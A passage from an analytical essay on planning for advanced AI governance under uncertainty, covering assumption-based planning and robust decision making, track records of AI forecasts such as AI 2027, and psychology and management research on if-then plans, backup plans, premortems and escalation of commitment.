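The example inspection scheme assumes that the rival will let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. This assumption is load-bearing, because the joint scheme cannot exist without it. It is also vulnerable, because a new leader could refuse, a military crisis could end the talks, or the rival could decide that the inspectors were spies.

A friendly speech would be a poor signpost because it is easy to give and might be insincere. A series of trial visits on agreed dates would be better. One cancelled visit might mean little, so officials could decide beforehand to change the plan if two in a row are cancelled.

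As a shaping action, engineers could build a device that counts chips without revealing what they are computing, so the rival would have less reason to fear spying. As hedging actions, they could make sure a domestic regulator could also use the device, and officials could draft a domestic inspection law and train inspectors.

The government doesn't have to do all of this at once. Dewar and his co-authors say an action can wait if there will be enough warning to complete it before the assumption fails, or if it can be done quickly enough afterward. Talks might collapse within a week. A law that officials can draft in a month can probably wait, but if inspectors need two years of training, the training has to start now.

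### Robust Decision Making

Assumption-Based Planning considers a few broken assumptions in depth. Robust Decision Making tests a policy against far more futures, including combinations of assumptions that nobody would think to write a story about. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the method aims to improve decisions without first improving predictions. It relies on exploratory modelling, which means running a computer model many times under different assumptions to see what follows from each.

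Analysts and officials first agree on the options, the uncertainties and what would count as success. The analysts then run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for conditions that many of the failures share, revise the policy to cope with those conditions, and run it again. People don't need to discuss how likely the remaining dangerous conditions are, or whether protection is worth the cost, until then.

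A toy model of the joint inspection scheme has 48 possible futures. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in one to six years, training inspectors takes one to four years, and the rival either cooperates or refuses. The scheme succeeds if the rival cooperates and the inspectors are ready by the time the danger arrives. It succeeds in 18 futures and fails in 30. In 24 of the failures the rival refuses, and in the other six the inspectors are late.

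If the inspectors can also work under a domestic law, the scheme succeeds in 36 futures and fails in 12. In all 12, the danger arrives before the inspectors are trained, so the next thing to test is a shorter training course. The scheme fails in a quarter of the listed futures, but the real chance of failure could be 5% or 60%, depending on how likely each future is.

### How people have used these methods on AI policy

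AI policy researchers have shown some interest in both methods, but much of their recent work uses the ideas without running the models. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues for Robust Decision Making because company safety policies focus on preventing harm and include little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans in it that cover what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Officials could compare the plans to look for gaps, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised.

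This proposal would test plans against each other before a crisis, but Mengesha gives reasons why companies might resist it. The benefits would be spread across society, while the companies that slowed down or paid for standby staff would bear the costs. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague when they negotiate with regulators and rivals.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, use something close to option value. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They want the United States to avoid disaster however AGI develops and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

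In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) brought together members of Congress and outside experts to discuss warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" actions the government could take. Warning signs are much like signposts. No-regrets actions may be hard to find, since even the reusable plan in the example loses 3 points if technology advances slowly.

Girven describes RAND exercises in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders played through AGI crises. His team ran 52 games across nine scenarios, with over 1,400 hours of play. The games can reveal where people hesitate or lack a plan, which a computer model probably wouldn't. But 52 games can't cover many combinations of circumstances.

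The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as factors are added. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, describes a paper on European competition law whose factors could combine in 486 ways. The paper mostly looked at one factor at a time, so it could have missed effects that appear only when factors combine. Another paper listed 14 factors that could combine in over 15 million ways. It used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, which are only as reliable as the forecasts.

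A computer could simulate all 15 million futures, but someone would first have to write equations linking a policy to its results. Water planners can start from a tested model of a river, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI company or a rival government responds to a new rule, so millions of simulations could all rely on the same bad guess.

### Invented payoffs, missing futures and timid choices

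People often object to decision models because someone has to make up the payoffs. In the invented example, if the rigid plan's best score were 70 instead of 60, its expected value would rise from −1.5 to 0.5, and it would beat having no plan. An official who wanted that plan could easily justify the extra 10 points. This is a good reason to distrust a single total, but less of a reason to distrust the thresholds, because a critic can put in other numbers and see whether the ranking changes. Governments could ask a plan's opponents to supply some of the scores.

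The list of futures might also leave out the one that happens. Suppose the rival reads about the inspection scheme, takes it for a trick and speeds up its AI programme, and the reusable plan scores −60. The table doesn't include this future, but if it had more than about a 14% chance, having no plan would be better than having the reusable plan. Running thousands of futures doesn't solve this, because the computer only varies what analysts have put into the model. In an online discussion, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of these methods accepts that the choice of futures can be arbitrary, but thinks there are better ways to choose them than guesswork. Sometimes people think of the right future and reject it. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940 who dismissed the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air.

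Critics also worry that robustness favours timid choices, but whether it does depends on the rule. Max-min, a common rule, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example it picks having no plan, because 0 is better than −3 or −20. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, calls this rule's choices "often too conservative". Minimax regret picks the reusable plan instead, because it also counts what a government loses by doing too little. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, the regret rule led to faster cuts in emissions.

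Still, the reusable plan scores 20 points less than the rigid one if the rival cooperates, and a government with good evidence that the chance of cooperation is above 48% should choose the rigid plan. If a treaty is possible only for a short period, a government that has spread its money across preparations for every possible future may not have enough inspectors to make the treaty work.

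## Forecasting records: how often AI plans start from wrong premises

The invented inspection scheme depended on a future that the government gave a 20% chance. Real planners can't look that number up, but they can check how earlier forecasts about AI turned out. The record covers only a few years, and much of it consists of forecasters grading their own forecasts. Some of their dates were too early and others too late, several by more than a year. There is much less evidence on how well they predict what governments and companies will do.

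### How its authors graded *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project filled its story *AI 2027* with dated figures so that people could check it later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each figure for 2025 had moved compared with the story. They estimated that events overall had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, a change the story placed ten months ahead would take a little over 15 months.

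That total depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The two authors were grading their own predictions, so it is mildly reassuring that they preferred the lower figure.

The separate scores vary a lot:

- Benchmarks: the story had AI systems rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems. The best real score was 74.5%.
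- Money: OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The story had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI was worth that in October.
- Task length: on METR's measure, the length of coding task that AI agents complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph that the authors had published, because the graph contained an error.
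- Research speed-up: AI was helping AI researchers less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the speed-up was only 17% of the predicted amount, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A co-author of the scenario replied that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Another outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found the mid-2025 predictions only about a month late, but acknowledged that these were the easiest to verify. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their own figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

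They gave no number for the qualitative predictions, most of which they judged to be on pace. Some of these were good calls, such as AI assistants that could order a meal but struggled to find many users. Others were hardly predictions. The story describes companies training a model to follow a written specification, which the authors admit was already true when they published. A commenter on the grading pointed out that the story describes developers updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often.

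### Ahead of the story, or far behind it

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

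Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. Progress had surprised the forecasters twice in one year, first by falling behind the forecast and then by overtaking it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their newer model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%.

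One investigation of one company is a narrow basis for a global forecast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish and that METR's researchers disagreed about some of it.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite verdict on the same scenario. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside those companies. By his calculation, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own correction for vague or impossible requests. He says *AI 2027* overestimated the length of tasks AI could complete at that success rate by more than a hundredfold, though he credits it with warning of a gap between benchmarks and real work.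 He also cites two economists who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before.

Naam and the AI Futures Project could both be right about what they measured. AI can greatly speed up a research team while failing at most long tasks, if people divide up the work and catch the mistakes. But an official who wants to know whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow would get a different answer from each, and would have to decide which measure the plan depends on.

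### Experts mostly expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that forecasts AI progress. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the panel's forecasts and his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it.

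On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group, but AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists thought METR's 80% measure would reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion in July.

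AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In December 2024, the survey group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems. Todd thinks it is probably right, although mathematicians may take years to validate it. His own forecast was also poor, as he had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

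Todd argues that people underestimate AI, and he relies heavily on benchmarks, which Naam distrusts as evidence. Other forecasts were too high on one measure and too low on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of predictions for the year ahead. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also report that respondents underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half.

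Todd says that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. That would be a small error for an investor with a ten-year horizon, but an agency hiring inspectors could easily run out of budget if it had to wait three times as long as expected.

### Dates that move in both directions

Forecasters also revise their dates, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then almost back to where they started. *AI 2027* put the start of very rapid progress in 2027. Its authors moved their dates later during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and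 Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly in August. In November, everyone who wrote the latest update said that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. Lifland's median for that had been about 2030.

The forecasters' simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50%. He thinks shorter timelines are right, but worries that some people are overreacting to one report and that others are only now accepting what they should have months ago.

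On Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part, the predicted date for the first "weakly general" AI instead moved earlier and then later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. January 2026 passed and the question stayed open. Other readings of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave medians in October and November 2027, and one with about 1,800 forecasters gave September 2027, all more than a year and a half after the January 2026 median.

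People often compare these dates as if they all referred to "AGI", but they refer to different things:

| Milestone | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median in April 2026: mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project in November 2026: probably 2027 |
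| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project in November 2026: 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Weakly general AI | An easier milestone than Metaculus's "general AI" | Metaculus, undated: September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | AI passes a very hard Turing test and several exams, and can assemble a complicated model car | Metaculus, undated: November 2030 |

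According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, the Metaculus question on general AI requires a system to assemble a model car. A system that couldn't do this wouldn't count as general AI, even if it could take over all AI research. A government that wants to act before AI can automate research shouldn't base its schedule on forecasts for this question, because they also depend on progress in robotics.

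### Errors about people and governments

A forecaster can be right about when a technology will arrive and still be wrong about what people will do with it. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the lead is at most two months. A plan that relies on the leader slowing down while it is safely ahead would be at risk of failing even if every capability arrived on schedule.

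Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay series, made a similar mistake about China. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage, because Chinese models are only about three to six months behind. The scorecard leaves open his prediction that the American government would launch a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

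Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that someone who missed the publication date could take the scenario for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. That is impressive, but people remember this forecast because it did well, so it is weak evidence of how accurate four-year forecasts usually are. It was also less accurate in places, and one of the AI Futures Project's authors has since acknowledged that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared.

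Todd thinks some forecasts about society were right. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects from AI on employment or economic growth by now.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 didn't. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half. In one partial success, American opposition to data centres became a campaign issue, but the report had also predicted that it would affect the 2026 election results.

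If a plan relied on three such predictions, each with an independent 48% chance of coming true, all three would come true only about 11% of the time. That figure is probably too low for most plans, because planners can choose safer assumptions than people who are trying to make interesting predictions, and because assumptions often turn out right or wrong together. It still suggests that a planner should expect at least one premise to prove wrong within a year or so.

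Errors about timing are much better documented than errors about politics and society. Forecasts of pace can be checked against benchmark scores and revenue figures, and new ones come out every few weeks. Forecasts about governments are fewer and vaguer, and their deadlines are often years away. The main findings in Lifland and Kokotajlo's numerical grading concern benchmarks, money, computing power and research speed, and none concerns government action. The shortage of recorded political errors is therefore no reason to trust a plan's political assumptions, and a treaty or inspection scheme depends on governments at least as much as on the pace of AI progress.

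### What the spread means for a planner

A plan that assumes a single date for the crucial events in AI development will probably have the date wrong. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case those events come later. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a great deal, so better forecasting may narrow the range of likely dates without removing the uncertainty.

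Adding detail makes a forecast even more likely to be wrong. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work through, even if any particular one is improbable. Someone who writes a detailed scenario for analysis has already accepted that much of it won't happen.

Planners also need conditional forecasts, which these records hardly test. To choose between policies, an official has to know what would happen under each one, but can only observe what happened under the policy the government chose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if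 this happens, what follows?"). The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is also conditional, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments agreed to a pause and the predicted events didn't happen on time, that would not refute the forecast, and the pause might have been a success.

A list of missed dates can't show whether a plan was worth making. If a government had read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and started training inspectors for 2027, it would have seen the forecast date change twice by November 2026, but the inspectors would have continued the same training.

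## Experiments and surveys on whether planning helps

That example is imaginary, but psychologists have tested planning on real people. In their best experiments, they answer Wildavsky's question directly by choosing at random who makes a plan and then seeing who does better. But in nearly all of these studies, circumstances stay as the planners expected. In few studies does something change after people have made the plan, and most of those are short laboratory tasks.

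### If-then plans

The plan that psychologists have tested most is the implementation intention, or if-then plan, a single sentence that links an action to a situation, such as going jogging if it is evening and work is over. The comparison group usually has only a goal, such as getting fit. AI companies' if-then commitments take the same form, but they are promises to other people rather than to oneself.

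Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 of these tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). The tests involved over 8,000 people, according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011). The average effect was d = 0.65, meaning that the planners' average score was 0.65 standard deviations better than that of people without a plan. If scores follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74% of the people without a plan, compared with 50% if planning had no effect.

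Later research suggests the effect is smaller. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a glossary entry on this research, gives their overall average as 0.36 and their average for behaviour as 0.27. Such averages tend to be too high because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. One statistical correction for this lowered the overall average to 0.35, and another lowered it to 0.15. At 0.15, the average person with a plan does better than only about 56% of people without one.

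The Behavioral Scientist describes a study outside the laboratory of 114 women at a rural English medical practice, some of whom wrote down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening. Within three months, 92% of the women who wrote down a plan had attended, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were highly motivated, though, and only half of the women who received the study's questionnaire had returned it.

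The other study covered 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked some of them when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among the people on the call list and 42.9% among those who got no call, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. Many people on the list never picked up, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 points. It was 9.1 points in households with one eligible voter, but the researchers found no significant effect in households with several. Perhaps people who live with other voters had already made a plan, in which case the call helped only those who wouldn't have planned without it.

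Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people stated the plan in if-then form, rehearsed it and strongly wanted the result. A company can easily write its safety framework in if-then form, and its staff can rehearse it by running drills. Strongly wanting the result is harder if a commercial rival is about to release a model. The "if" part of the plan also needs to be specific. The Behavioral Scientist points out that a student who resolves to study if she has time has not made the hardest decision. A company that promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous has made the same mistake, because it still has to decide what counts as too dangerous.

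A woman who plans her own screening also carries out the plan and benefits from it, whereas different people usually write an AI governance plan, carry it out, and benefit from it. These experiments are evidence about how well plans work as instructions, and the evidence is strongest for people who follow their own plans.

### When following the plan starts to hurt

An if-then plan is supposed to make an action almost automatic, so people might keep doing it after it has stopped making sense. Legrand, Bieleke and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Nothing Will Stop Me?* by adding a cost after people had made their plans. It is one of the few experiments that bear directly on plans whose assumptions fail.

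Participants saw a coloured card on a screen, followed by four more cards, and had to choose either of the two that matched it as fast as they could. Half had only the goal of choosing a correct card quickly. The others also memorised a plan: if they saw a card of the right colour, they would press its key as quickly as possible. One matching card always appeared 150 milliseconds before the rest, so choosing it was the fastest response. But each time participants chose it, they heard a burst of white noise in the first experiment, had to press the space bar repeatedly in the second, and lost money in the third.

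The three experiments involved 240 students. Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, report how often each group chose the early card in the first and last quarters of the task:

| Cost of choosing the early card | Goal only: first quarter, last quarter | If-then plan: first quarter, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 73.6%, 60.2% | 72.4%, 70.0% |
| Repeated key presses | 73.4%, 63.4% | 73.8%, 76.6% |
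| Losing money | 59.9%, 39.0% | 72.1%, 30.5% |

The planners put up with noise and extra key presses, while the other participants gradually gave in. When the early card cost them money, the planners gave it up faster than the others. Their use of it fell by about 42 percentage points, compared with 21 points for people with only a goal. The planners also became less committed to the goal itself.

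This is mildly reassuring about instructions, because people with a firm rule dropped it when their losses from following it grew too large. But the students noticed the losses at once, knew what had caused them and could stop without asking anyone. An outdated AI rule may harm people other than those following it, or cause harm only years later, and an inspector who notices the problem may have no power to change the rule.

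Planners may also overlook a better option they didn't plan for. Legrand and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people with if-then plans had a lower opinion of unplanned ways to reach their goal and were less likely to use them. A government whose officials have all prepared for a treaty could miss a good chance to pass a domestic inspection law.

A plan can also work in circumstances slightly different from the ones it describes. Bieleke and colleagues report a study of 133 British office workers who wanted to exercise more. Some planned responses to ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, and others planned for the general temptation not to exercise. Two months later both groups said they were exercising more, while a comparison group said it was exercising less. The general plans worked as well as the specific ones. If that holds for institutions, a plan for what officials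 should do if a company loses control of a model may be as useful as one that lists ten ways it could happen, and it would rest on fewer assumptions. But the workers rated their own exercise, and obstacles like a closed gym are easy to foresee.

### Backup plans and effort

The reusable inspection scheme was better than the rigid one largely because it included a backup plan for the inspectors to work at home if the rival refused to cooperate. In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) found across four experiments that people who thought through a backup plan did worse at their original task, a drawback that the payoff table left out.

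In each experiment, participants unscrambled sentences and could earn a small reward for doing well. In the first, 160 students could win an energy bar. Before they started, the researchers asked some of them to think of other ways to find free food on campus in case they didn't win. These students unscrambled an average of 4.21 sentences, compared with 4.48 for the rest. The rewards in the other experiments were an extra dollar or permission to skip a five-minute study. Participants who made backup plans scored 5% to 8% lower than the comparison group in the first three experiments and 28% lower in the fourth.

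Shin and Milkman also tested other explanations. In the second experiment, people who had only read about easy ways to save five minutes did as well as those who had read nothing, so the lower scores didn't come from knowing that the reward was easy to replace. In the third, people who had brainstormed about something else also did fine, so tiredness doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers think that a backup plan makes failure less painful, so people want success less. In the fourth experiment, backup planners said they had wanted the dollar less, and this accounted for a quarter to a third of the difference in scores. But the researchers asked only after the task, and people who had done badly may have decided that they had never much wanted the dollar. Most of the results also only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

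In these experiments, a backup plan is a different, less attractive goal that people turn to if they fail at the first. A domestic law to use if a treaty fails would be a backup in this sense, and diplomats who know about it might bargain less hard. A second route to the same goal, such as a second device for verifying the same treaty, does not count as a backup, and earlier research found that having one makes people more committed.

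The experiments ended before anyone used a backup plan, so they measured the harm from having one but not the benefit. The earlier inspection example shows roughly how the two might compare. Suppose a treaty is worth 60 points and has a 20% chance of success, and a domestic scheme is worth 10 points if the treaty fails. If preparing the domestic scheme made everyone try slightly less hard and cut the treaty's chance to 19%, the loss would be 0.6 points and the gain about 8. If the treaty's chance fell by 28%, as the scores did in the worst experiment, it would be 14.4%, with a loss of about 3.4 points and a gain of about 8.6. A backup can therefore be worth preparing even if it reduces effort, as long as the original plan is fairly likely to fail.

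Shin and Milkman expect a backup plan to do little harm when success depends mainly on luck or other things outside a person's control, and they suggest that it may do less damage if somebody else makes it. A government could follow that suggestion by having one team negotiate the treaty and another draft the domestic law.

Planning can also take a problem off people's minds. *Consider it done!* (2011) reports experiments in which unfinished goals gave people intrusive thoughts while they read and made them worse at solving anagrams. These effects disappeared once people had made specific plans for the goals, even though they hadn't achieved them. This is useful for someone with other work to do, but it could also create false assurance. For example, a minister who has approved an AI emergency plan may stop worrying about AI emergencies before anyone has hired the staff it requires.

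### Imagining other futures, and imagining failure

In scenario planning, people work through several different futures. Its defenders say this makes people less sure of any one forecast. Paul Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), tested this by asking business students for ranges they were confident would contain an uncertain quantity. Working with scenarios tended to widen the ranges. This is usually an improvement, because most people give ranges that are too narrow, but a wide range can still miss the true value.

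In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with more conventional planning methods in an experiment on management students. Students who went through the full scenario process were less prone to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as a 70% chance of success rather than a 30% chance of failure. This resistance to framing could help an official who reads an AI company's account of its own risks.

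*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, is closer to AI governance because it tested professionals. Transport experts judged long-term investments before and after working with scenarios. Their opinion of an investment tended to rise if it did well in the scenario and fall if it did badly. The scenarios did not reliably make them less confident, but experts who had seen several moved towards more flexible investments.

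That result supports scenario planning, since the investments that remain useful after an assumption proves wrong are usually the flexible ones. It is also a reason for caution about publishing a single scenario. If experts favour whatever works in the scenario they have just read, a vivid account of a treaty between the United States and China could lead them to overrate treaty inspectors as an investment. None of the three studies compared experts' judgements with what later happened, so they show that scenarios change judgements but not that they improve them.

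A premortem tests a plan by having the people who made it imagine that it has already failed and explain why. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or only possible, and that lay either in the past or in the future. People gave fuller explanations when the event was certain, and whether they looked forwards or backwards made little difference. The study did not check whether the explanations were correct, although popular accounts often cite it to claim that premortems make people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome. Telling a team that its plan has definitely failed therefore probably helps it think of more reasons, but the study provides no evidence that the longer list contains the right one.

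Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Some did a premortem, while others criticised the plan in more ordinary ways, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. Confidence in the plan fell most among those who did the premortem. That is an improvement only if they had been overconfident, which nobody could determine without an epidemic to test the plan.

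Together these studies give limited support to planning as a form of analysis. Spending an hour imagining failure seems to be a quick way to make a team doubt its AI plan, and a team with doubts may look for the assumptions the plan most depends on. The experiments didn't test whether teams find those assumptions.

### Teams that have to change the plan

Plans for advanced AI usually need many people to act together. Leslie DeChurch and Craig Haas, in *Examining Team Planning Through an Episodic Lens* (2008), distinguished three kinds of team planning. In deliberate planning, a team chooses a main course of action in advance. In contingency planning, it also decides in advance what to do if that course fails. In reactive planning, it changes course during the work. They found that reactive planning was the best predictor of how well a team did.

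Lindblom would have expected this, and people who think the world can muddle through AI might cite it. But a team may adjust well in the middle of a task partly because its members agreed beforehand on what they were trying to do. Comparing teams that replanned well with teams that replanned badly can't settle whether Eisenhower was right that planning beforehand helps, because the better teams may have had more capable members.

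Even so, the result suggests that a government shouldn't spend all its preparation time writing a plan. It could also have officials practise changing the plan, for example by giving them one for an AI emergency and telling them halfway through a drill that the company involved has stopped answering calls.

### Holding on to a failing course

The card experiments suggested that people give up a plan when it starts to cost them money. Research on escalation of commitment found nearly the opposite. Escalation means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in.

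In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive at a company with two struggling divisions. Some chose which division should get extra research money, while the others read that an earlier executive had made the choice. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves and learned that it had gone badly gave the chosen division about $13 million on average, compared with roughly $8 million to $10 million in the other three groups.

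Like the card experiments, this one tests the question directly, because the students learned that their expectation was wrong and then had to decide what to do. Those who had inherited the failing choice were less attached to it than those who had made it. Staw proposed that people keep investing to justify their first decision.

Three things may explain why the two sets of experiments had such different results. The card players had followed a rule that the researchers gave them, so they had nothing to justify. They lost money on each choice, while Staw's students were spending an imaginary company's budget. The card players could see that the early card would keep costing them money, whereas a struggling division might still recover. The leaders of an AI agency are more like Staw's students on all three points. They have publicly defended the plan, they are spending taxpayers' money, and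 they can always hope that the treaty talks will revive next year.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of several decades of this research. People were more likely to escalate if they were personally responsible for the first decision, had already spent a lot of time or money, or were close to finishing. They were less likely to escalate if they had information about what else the money could buy.

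These findings suggest two simple precautions. Officials who didn't write an AI plan could decide whether to continue it, and each review could begin with a list of other uses for the same staff and budget. However, officials who are new to a plan may abandon a good one just because they don't understand it.

### Organisations that plan

Surveys of real organisations are closer to AI governance than experiments with word puzzles are, but they are worse at showing causes. *Should Entrepreneurs Plan or Just Storm the Castle?* (Jan Brinckmann, Dietmar Grichnik and Diana Kapsa, 2010) combined 46 studies of business planning covering 11,046 small firms. Firms that planned tended to perform better. The link was weaker among new firms than established ones, probably because new firms know less about their customers and have less experience to plan from. An agency set up to govern advanced AI would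 be in much the same position.

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (Bert George, Richard Walker and Joost Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of public and private organisations and found a moderate positive link between strategic planning and performance. The link was strongest when researchers measured performance as effectiveness, meaning whether the organisation reached its goals. But an organisation can reach its goals by choosing easy ones. An AI agency that planned to publish four reports and did so would count as effective by this measure, regardless of how dangerous AI models had become.

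A correlation like this can arise even if planning does nothing. One reason is reverse causation, since success may lead to planning when profitable firms can afford planning departments. Researchers can partly address this by recording which firms plan and measuring their performance later, but a firm that was already doing well may continue to do well for reasons unrelated to planning.

Survivorship can also bias the results, since a survey usually reaches only organisations that still exist. Suppose 100 firms have plans and 100 do not. Planning leads the first group to make one large bet each, and half of them go bankrupt while the other half earn profits of 12%. Among the firms without plans, ten go bankrupt and the rest earn 8%. A researcher who surveys the survivors will find that planners are more profitable, although five times as many of them failed. Survivorship could instead make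 planning look less useful than it is if planning mostly saves weak firms, because those firms would stay in the survey and lower the planners' average.

Neither meta-analysis separates organisations whose assumptions held from those whose assumptions failed. James Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell came closer in *Strategic Decision Processes* (1984) by studying the forest products industry, which was unstable at the time and where assumptions often failed. They interviewed executives at 27 firms about how thoroughly each firm would analyse a problem before making a decision. The more thorough firms performed worse. In a companion study of paint manufacturers, whose industry was stable, Fredrickson found the opposite.

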